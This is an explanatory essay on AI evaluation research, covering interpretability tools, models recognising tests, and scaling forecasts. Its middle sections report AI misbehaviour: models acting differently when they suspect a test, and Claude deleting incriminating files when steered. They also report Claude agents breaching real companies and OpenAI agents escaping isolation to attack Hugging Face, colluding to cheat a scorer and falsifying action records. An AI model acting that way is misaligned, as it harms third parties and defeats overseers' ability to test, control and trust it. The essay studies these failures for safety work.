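In *Pando*, published in April 2026, the true cause of each model's decisions is known because Zhong and colleagues planted the hidden rules themselves. Each model was a copy of Gemma 2 2B that had to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields, including colour and horsepower. Its rule was a randomly generated decision tree that depended on one to four of the fields. An invented example is to buy the car if it is red and has more than 200 horsepower.

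An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote down a rule, and used it to predict 90 others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability method. These are the results for models with no training in explaining their decisions:

| Information added to the ten decisions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% |
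| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |
| Gradients | 77.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% |

The gradient method measures how strongly each field affects the decision. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let x_t be the list of numbers that enters the network for token t. Then:

importance of a field = Σ |∂Δ/∂x_t|, summed over the tokens in that field

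Relevance patching also scores each field by its effect on the decision, but calculates the effect differently. A model may represent the colour of a car clearly whether or not colour matters to its decision, so reading its representations doesn't reveal the rule. The researchers checked this by measuring how much of the variation in each method's scores depended on whether the field was in the rule. The share was about 56% for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but no more than about 2% for the logit lens and sparse autoencoder features.

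Knowing which fields a rule uses is not enough to predict its output, because a rule with four fields can contain 15 separate tests, each with its own threshold. Relevance patching raised a combined score for naming the right fields by 17 percentage points but improved the predictions by less than 5. A simple program with no access to the model scored 77.1%, almost as high as gradients, by taking a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten examples. However, the program was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not have.

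The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods. It tried 78 variations, gained only one or two percentage points over relevance patching, and found no new kind of useful signal.

### Objections to the negative results

CHIVE let predictors read activations but not intervene, because editing the prompt would simply run the experiment and changing the activations would come close. This restriction is reasonable for a test of prediction, but it excludes the methods best suited to establishing a cause.

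*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what interventions can add. The researchers asked two small open models to judge whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. A suggestion that the writer was at fault reduced one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, although the researchers found the suggestion mentioned in only 113 of 500 responses. To trace its influence, they kept the text of a response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion. They then trained a small network to edit the model's activations so that one set of probabilities became more like the other.

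The edits pointed to the wording of the question and to filler such as spaces and line breaks. When the researchers patched activations there in the original models, they confirmed that much of the influence passed through those places. A person reading the response would probably not have thought to look there. But Im and colleagues began with a suggestion they had inserted themselves, so the method located an influence they already knew about.

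CHIVE didn't test gradients either, and *Pando* suggests they would be worth trying. They might not work as well, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, and renaming `max` to `a` is a large change.

Another objection is that the models were small and their mistakes fairly simple. A frontier model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly than Gemma represents its confusion about a function. But more capable models could also be harder to explain. Karvonen and colleagues found fewer behaviours with a concrete cause in Qwen3.5-397B than in the smaller models.

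Perhaps the transcript was already so informative that the tools had little to add. The baseline of 0.81 is well below perfect, but nobody knows how high a predictor could score without running the edits. The researchers also tested a reasoning model, using only claims where the baseline predictor was unsure. This lowered the baseline to 0.78, but the tools still gave no improvement.

The same kinds of tools had helped in some auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning puts something into the activations that is absent from the prompt. If a model has been fine-tuned to hide a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that the conversation gives no reason to expect. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, among many other things the model represents, so it doesn't stand out.

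In a comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the study a fair test and says it lowered their confidence in the tools. But they expect the tools to help most where editing the prompt can't show why a model behaved as it did. For example, a model might avoid causing harm because it has recognised a test, and it is very hard to write a realistic version of the same test in which somebody could be killed. CHIVE can't show whether the tools work in such cases, because it relies on behaviour whose causes researchers can check by editing the prompt.

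### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. After one of its own answers, the model was shown a proposed edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such examples, using investigations that Claude Opus ran. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it had run on itself, which is closer to the situation of a developer with no stronger model available.

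Both models improved substantially, and on new investigations they did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on questions about planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user gave an opinion about a moral dispute, and the researchers asked whether the model would have judged differently without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its judgement and in 9% of the others.

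When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true the other way round. The models had therefore probably learned general patterns in how the other model, or their own, tends to behave, rather than learning to look inside themselves. However, an earlier study of planted hints with the same two models did find an advantage for self-prediction.

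When the models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words, their explanations on new investigations helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Yes-or-no predictions are more reliable but less useful, since a developer can usually run the edit instead. The training data also describe one version of one model, so developers would need new experiments to know whether the predictions still held after a capability gain.

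### How far can developers rely on the tools?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known optimistic answer in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted a tool like an MRI scan that could reveal deception, power-seeking and other problems before a model's release. He set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", and said he would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years, but he worried that very powerful AI might arrive sooner.

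CHIVE doesn't directly test this goal, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining it. For example, a tool might reveal that a model represents concealment without showing what caused the model to conceal anything. But Anthropic also uses such tools to interpret behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. If a card states that a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate, readers will take this as a causal claim that the model wouldn't have done it otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, now recommend treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence. They also think it would be useful for system cards to separate what the tools revealed from what a reader could see in the transcript, which most case studies don't do.

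In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubted that current research would produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or any other method. He still thought interpretability was worth pursuing as one of several layers of protection. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view: the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

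His later work is consistent with this. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that his team had moved from trying to reverse engineer whole models to working on tasks where it could measure success. He also co-wrote *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which recommends such oracles for open-ended questions but warns that they "still hallucinate frequently".

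Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has a more basic doubt about mechanistic methods. He argued in 2025 that large neural networks may be too complicated to reduce to mechanisms people can follow. He would rather start with representations spread across many neurons and study how they relate to behaviour. The success of simple probes supports him to some extent, but in the *AuditBench* games, steering models towards honesty, which also acts on representations, gave worse results than ordinary chat. An older essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, objects more broadly that whatever people want to do with interpretability is probably easier without it. CHIVE supports that for ordinary mistakes, but gradients and relevance patching are a counterexample in *Pando*, at least when a model does not explain its own behaviour.

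Nanda's approach seems the most sensible of these, but the value of an extra layer depends on whether it catches what the others miss. Suppose someone reading transcripts misses 20% of serious faults, and an interpretability tool misses 50%. Together they miss 10% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the tool detects only faults the reader already catches. CHIVE's vaguer clues, which added 0.001 to the transcript-only score, were much closer to the second case. Developers therefore need to measure how much a tool adds to their existing checks, as well as how often it is right on its own.

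## When a system can tell a test from real use

A model that avoids harm out of settled habit can produce the same transcript as one that avoids harm because it has recognised a test. A model has evaluation awareness when it represents, in words or only internally, that it is being tested rather than in real use. It can recognise a test without saying so, and without behaving differently as a result.

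### How awareness distorts a test

Suppose a system takes a share r(D) of the situations in a range D for tests. Let f_T be its fault rate when it takes a situation for a test, and f_R its fault rate when it takes the situation for real. If the situations are otherwise alike, then:

F(s, D) = r(D) f_T + (1 − r(D)) f_R

If a system's fault rate is the same whether it takes a situation to be a test or real use, its ability to recognise tests doesn't affect how predictable it is. Now suppose that its fault rate is 0 when it takes a situation to be a test and 5% when it takes it to be real. If it recognises 60% of tests and mistakes 1% of real situations for tests, testers will measure a fault rate of 2%, while users will get 4.95%. These rates are the same whether or not the system mentions that it suspects a test, although a mention at least warns the testers.

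Tests can also exaggerate the faults a system shows in ordinary use, because it may behave less carefully when it classifies a situation as a test. The danger then comes from real situations that it misclassifies as tests.

Researchers can measure whether a model recognises tests by asking it to sort situations into tests and real use, or by training a probe to do so. They can also count how often it remarks, in its reasoning or answers, that a situation looks like a test. The effect of recognition on behaviour is the hardest to measure. The scenarios that make a model suspect a test are often the most extreme, so comparing runs with and without suspicion can't separate the effect of suspicion from that of the scenario. Researchers have to keep the scenario fixed, change whether the model takes it for a test, and see whether the fault rate changes.

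### How often models notice

Models have started to mention tests much more often. In a 2025 training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI studied, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that in scenarios invented by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models outright whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the earlier ones. It had apparently become more likely to raise the subject, rather than better at spotting tests.

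Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap between recognising a test and saying so in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and tried it on real chats and questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe at its best layer scored a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random chat over 70% of the time. A judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers. The prompts with the highest probe scores were not reliably the ones where the model mentioned a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model.

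That figure is hard to interpret because about 94% of answers have the same score, so even a probe that ranked all the others at the top would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. The probe may also have picked up differences in topic or style between the chats and the benchmark. Still, random directions did about as well as the probe at predicting the remarks in most models, so the remarks are a poor guide to what the probe measures.

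Heidari and colleagues also followed two of the models through training. Both already separated tests from chats after pre-training, before any assistant training, and did so more clearly after the first round of fine-tuning. Remarks about tests also became more common, rising from 0.9% to 6.1% of answers in the larger model.

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activations in words, to look for signs that Claude recognises a test without saying so. The descriptions showed such signs 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems taken from real software projects, and under 1% in conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

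The low figure for real conversations suggests that the autoencoder doesn't describe every input as a test. But ordinary chats differ from coding tasks in many ways, so real coding sessions would have been a better control. The autoencoder's descriptions can also be wrong. One from a blackmail test reads "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which is a fair description of the scenario whether or not Claude had thought of it. Even an accurate description would show only that Claude recognised the test, and a model that recognises a coding problem as part of a benchmark may still solve it in exactly the same way.

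### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

To test the effect on behaviour more directly before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version from the assistant-training stage with the final one. On tests of harmful behaviour, the features that strengthened most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

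The researchers chose 14 directions to suppress. Ten were sparse autoencoder features: these four and six others, such as one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the one at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from one direction v at a time, at every token:

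h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tuned it by hand because a weak push did nothing and a strong one produced nonsense. They excluded garbled answers from the results.

The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model an opportunity to do something harmful, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other sets:

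| Test | Mentions a test normally | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions with one direction suppressed | Harmful actions by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but suppressing only some of them led to harmful actions. One or two harmful actions in 100 prompts could be chance, but eight or nine are hard to explain that way. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no harmful actions, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

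In one scenario, Claude played an AI assistant that had been sharing its company's proprietary techniques with students and could delete the incriminating files before an inspection. Normally it refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed the "testing" direction, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Claude may therefore have refused partly because it was aware of the test, even though it hadn't said so. However, the steered model didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have made it reason less well.

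The directions may carry more than awareness of tests. Suppressing a model's representation of "fake or suspicious content" presumably makes it less likely to recognise tests, but may also make it less likely to recognise fraud. The model might then comply with a dishonest request that it would have refused in real use because the request looked suspicious. The control using random features doesn't rule this out. A better control would suppress the same representation in scenarios that the model already takes to be real. Most of the increase in bad behaviour came from compliance with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, rather than from the model pursuing its own aims.

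Anthropic concluded that awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, and how much it explains depends heavily on the test. Suppressing awareness along the most effective direction removed roughly three-quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but suppression removed only a small fraction on research sabotage. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and on the honeypots some directions made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on awareness.

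Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gives another reason to think the improvement was partly real: the model also improved on tests that contain too little context to distinguish them from real use. Apollo Research was more cautious. It found no deception in its tests of an early version, compared with rates of up to 12% on some tasks for other models, but it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the low rate. The model unambiguously mentioned a test 58% of the time, and in at least some cases it was more likely to be honest when it did.

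*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes related work on models that researchers have trained to act differently in evaluations. Researchers can use these models to check the steering method, because they know how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test and can see whether suppressing its suspicion brings out that behaviour.

Models' awareness of being tested also complicated later evaluations. Anthropic declined to report full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusations in the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, because the model had so often recognised them as tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for the same reason. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations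 largely distinguished tests from real use. It described the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest".

### When a supposed test is real

A system can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. The term r(D) f_T in the formula covers this case when D is the range of real situations. The term is easy to overlook because r(D) is normally small for real situations, but r(D) can be large when developers put a model in a simulation that has a gap they don't know about.

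Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from third-party test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, each was doing an offensive security exercise and wrongly assumed it was still in a simulation. Anthropic found the three incidents when it reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. The earliest had taken place in April, about three months before anyone noticed.

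The review covered 141,006 runs, so the three incidents amount to about one in 47,000. To estimate the chance that a model will attack a real target when it can reach one, we would have to divide by the number of runs with a route to the outside, which was presumably much smaller. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A single f_R therefore wouldn't describe all of them, and three incidents are too few to estimate one for each.

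These models had permission to attack what they took for fictional targets. Their mistake about the setting may explain much of their behaviour, without any goal of harming a real company. But the same models could make that mistake in real use if someone persuaded them that a real target was part of an exercise.

### What investigators learned from the OpenAI agents

Anthropic had begun its review because of a larger incident at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

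A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

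Unlike the Claude models, these agents don't seem to have mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. METR found that they often described the attack as outside the task, and found no case where an agent decided it was intended. Some expressed ethical doubts, but few changed course. One concluded "We should continue" after noting that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

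The agents were right that they were in a test, and this seems to have made their behaviour worse. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They believed, wrongly, that it would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about it. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave an interest in the scorer as a reason, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. (An agent could have several reasons.)

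*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had argued that written reasoning can help investigators identify the causes of an incident. It was especially useful here because the agents showed little interest in altering it. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but they seemed to assume that no scorer would read their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning.

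The evidence about motives is still limited. The transcripts were too long for METR to read by hand, so it relied on analyst agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents involved. The analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were analysing. METR had no time to check the counts of reasons carefully, and it couldn't rule out that the analysts were deliberately deceiving it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of actions, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

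The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore couldn't test whether it would still have joined if given a solvable task or told that no scorer would read its transcript. The agents' stated reasons are plausible, but nobody has tested them with the kind of edit that CHIVE uses. The agreed scope excluded how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's own investigation traced the behaviour back more than two months before the attack and blamed a failure of alignment as much as of security.

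It is hard to tell from the incident how the agents would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR also thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it didn't assess this. The public would therefore use a different system from the one in the incident. They would also use it in different situations, since few users would run thousands of agents for days on tasks that are often impossible. But tests with one agent and a solvable task would probably have missed the behaviour, even with the filters off.

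### Designing better tests

Making tests more realistic can reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic added a filter to its automated auditor that rejects some needlessly implausible scenarios, but this lowered Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores by only about a fifth. Some scenarios are hard to make plausible because the situation is so unusual. For example, many people would also be suspicious of an email account that contained both a plan to replace the model and material for blackmailing the engineer responsible.

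Testers could also discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. As Anthropic points out, this works only if the model always mentions its suspicions. Training a model not to mention them would probably backfire, as similar training did when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat.

Tests drawn from real use avoid some artificial details. A developer could take a record of a real session, with the user's permission, stop it at an important point and let a new model continue. But once the new model does something the old one didn't, the record no longer shows what happens next, so another program has to invent the user's or computer's response. Even with real material, a model may recognise the test. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects, but Claude seemed to recognise a quarter of them as tests, perhaps because of their format or because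 it had seen the benchmark in training.

Developers can check test results against early use. While Anthropic's staff tried out versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary programming, a second model monitored about 10% of Sonnet's actions. On most of the dimensions it studied, Anthropic found no significant disagreement between tests, training and pilot use. This is good evidence about common behaviour, but much weaker evidence about rare opportunities to cause serious harm. If such an opportunity arises once in a million actions, a monitor that checks 100,000 actions has about a 10% chance of seeing one.

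Very realistic tests can fail for the same reason. Suppose a system can be certain that a situation is real in only one real case out of 100, and misbehaves only then. It would pass every test and still misbehave in 1% of real cases. More realistic tests help most against a model that becomes more careful whenever something looks odd, and least against one that waits until it is sure before misbehaving.

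Developers can check whether making a test more realistic has helped by repeating the steering experiment on each new version. If suppressing the system's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour on the old version but not on the new one, developers could put more trust in the new results, provided that the steering still worked. Anthropic suggests using such experiments as feedback on the tests.

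Realism also makes containment more important. If a test looks exactly like real use, a model that gets out of it can't tell that it has. Telling the model that everything is simulated doesn't solve this, because the statement becomes false as soon as the isolation fails, and it may also make the model careless. Developers therefore need to verify the isolation independently and monitor tests as they run. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of possible internet access, and OpenAI's plan includes stronger network protections and monitoring of its agents' written reasoning.

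## Predicting what a more capable system will do

Even a perfectly realistic test measures only the system tested. Before developers train or release a successor, they may want to forecast its average error on text, its particular skills, its dispositions (what it tends to do with those skills), and how often it will fail in some rare and serious way. Average error is by far the easiest to predict, and dispositions are probably the hardest.

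### Average error

A model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase its size and training data, a regularity known as a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual formula:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of weights, d is the number of training tokens, and ε is the loss that would remain no matter how large p and d became. Researchers fit the constants to results from small models and then extrapolate.

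Suppose, using invented constants, that ε is 1.7 and ι is 0.3, and that there is so much data that the last term hardly matters. Multiplying the number of weights by ten then halves the middle term. If a model with a billion weights has a loss of 2.1, a model with 10 billion would have a loss of 1.9, and one with 100 billion would have a loss of 1.8. A developer who had fitted the curve could forecast the largest model's loss before paying to train it.

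Such curves have held over many orders of magnitude, but there is no agreed explanation for them. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents from the data and the architecture. Developers therefore have to measure the exponents, and they can't tell from the formula where it might stop working.

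Scaling laws are hard to measure accurately. The two best-known studies differ on how to use extra computation. The earlier one, from 2020, recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the data, and developers who followed it trained their models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. They could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so an experiment on a small model can mislead for reasons that hardly affect a larger one.

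Even an accurate forecast of loss gives little information about what the model will have learned. A fall in loss from 2.1 to 1.9 raises the geometric mean probability of the right next token from 12% to 15%, but the model could have improved at spelling, chemistry or persuasion.

### Skills that seem to appear suddenly

Some skills seem to be absent from smaller models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among these "emergent abilities", but describes their suddenness as contested. If skills do appear abruptly, tests on smaller models might give no warning of a dangerous one.

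Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps in ability come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer takes 30 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is q³⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Full success |
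|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 29.97 | 97% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 adds fewer than three correct steps, but it lifts full success from about 4% to 74%. Someone who scored only complete answers would see a skill appear almost from nothing. Small tests exaggerate the effect because they can miss a low success rate entirely. The model in the first row would score zero on a 100-question test about 88% of the time.

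Schaeffer and colleagues found that the GPT-3 family's sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

The same arithmetic gives the length of task a model can complete half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln q steps, where q is the accuracy per step. That is about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how scores on short questions can level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing quickly.

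This explains many jumps well, but it doesn't make them harmless. A model that completes a 30-step cyberattack 74% of the time is far more dangerous than one that completes it 4% of the time, even if accuracy per step improved smoothly from one to the other. Developers could have forecast the change only if they had known which steps to measure.

Real steps aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best open model fell below 50% full success within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. A forecast based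 on q³⁰ would have been too optimistic for the models that answered without reasoning.

Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest an explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers of different sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random starting point within each size, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some of the networks learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and the others failed, with few in between. The split was still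 there when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size.

If that holds for frontier models, the best available forecast for some skills is a probability. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises from 30% in one model to 70% in its successor. A developer who trains one model of each size might see the skill appear, see no change, or even see the skill vanish. Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large models repeatedly, so they re-randomised part of small Qwen models and trained the models further. They found a similar split in whether the models recovered the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

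*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Details such as the number of answer choices may have mattered, since one task had an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another. These figures come from existing experiments, and better methods might improve them, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of this kind as a challenge.

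### Recent forecasts and what happened

Forecasters can also extend a trend without explaining it. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2025 it reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was 60 minutes. Extending the trend by nine months gives about 146 minutes, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. METR later corrected a fault that had inflated recent figures by up to 20%, though the result is still well above the forecast.

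The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can all solve, shows how little time a forecaster may have. The foundation reported a best score by a frontier model of 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March 2026, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's 62.7% was with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, so a forecast would have needed to specify the harness as well as the model.

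Expert judgement has not been obviously more accurate than extrapolating trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its surveys substantially underestimates progress.

### Progress that test scores do not show

A jump in test scores would be less alarming if developers could predict it by looking inside the network. The clearest demonstration that this is possible comes from a tiny model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo a prime number, which works like addition on a clock face. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the clock has 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around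 to 13.

There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on only some of them. It soon got all of those right while doing badly on the rest. After a long period with no apparent change, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose sharply. Researchers call this grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the trained network used:

1. Turn each number into an angle. With a frequency of k, the number a becomes 360ka/113 degrees. For k = 1, 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°.
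2. Add the angles, using the sines and cosines of each: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The total is 401.4°, which is the same direction as 41.4°.
3. Give each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The angle for 13 is 41.4°, so 13 gets the highest possible score, 1.

At this frequency, 14 scores 0.998 and 13 scores 1, so the network could easily output 14 instead of 13. It therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. For k = 50, 14 scores −0.94 while 13 still scores 1, so the combined scores separate them clearly.

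Knowing the algorithm let the researchers measure its growth during training. One measure, restricted loss, removes every frequency except the few that the finished network relies on, to test how well the general algorithm works on its own. The other, excluded loss, removes only those few frequencies, to test how well the network performs without them. Both changed steadily before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The network had first memorised its examples, then built the general algorithm alongside the memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), accuracy jumped in that last phase because noise from the memorised answers had until then spoiled the general algorithm's output.

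A later explanation went further and made new predictions. Training includes a penalty on large weights, and a general algorithm can produce confident answers with smaller weights than a long list of memorised ones. With few examples, though, the list is short and memorising costs less. If so, a network that has already learned the general algorithm should go back to memorising when researchers continue its training on too little data. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed this reversal, along with a predicted intermediate case. (Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, offers another account of abrupt changes.)

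The original measures are weak as a warning system because Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they knew which frequencies to track. Barez and colleagues say that researchers typically build such measures at the end of training, then apply them to copies of the model saved earlier. A measure from one model might still give advance warning in the next if the next model learns the same mechanism, but it may not, even on the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work which found that transformers solve modular addition in either of two ways, named the Clock and the Pizza, so a measure built for one could miss the other.

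Only partial parallels exist in large models. The misaligned persona feature in GPT-4o gave early warning of misbehaviour, but OpenAI's researchers had found it by studying models that had already become misaligned. Monitoring it in new training runs would warn developers of a fault they already know about. Using internal measurements to predict a skill nobody has seen before is much harder.

### Dispositions

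Knowing that a successor will be able to carry out a 30-step plan isn't enough to predict whether it will choose a harmful one, because that also depends on the later stages of training, which developers change from one version to the next. There is some evidence of continuity. The training methods that Claude agents found for ten kinds of failure, for example, still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But that increase is modest compared with the difference between generations of frontier models.

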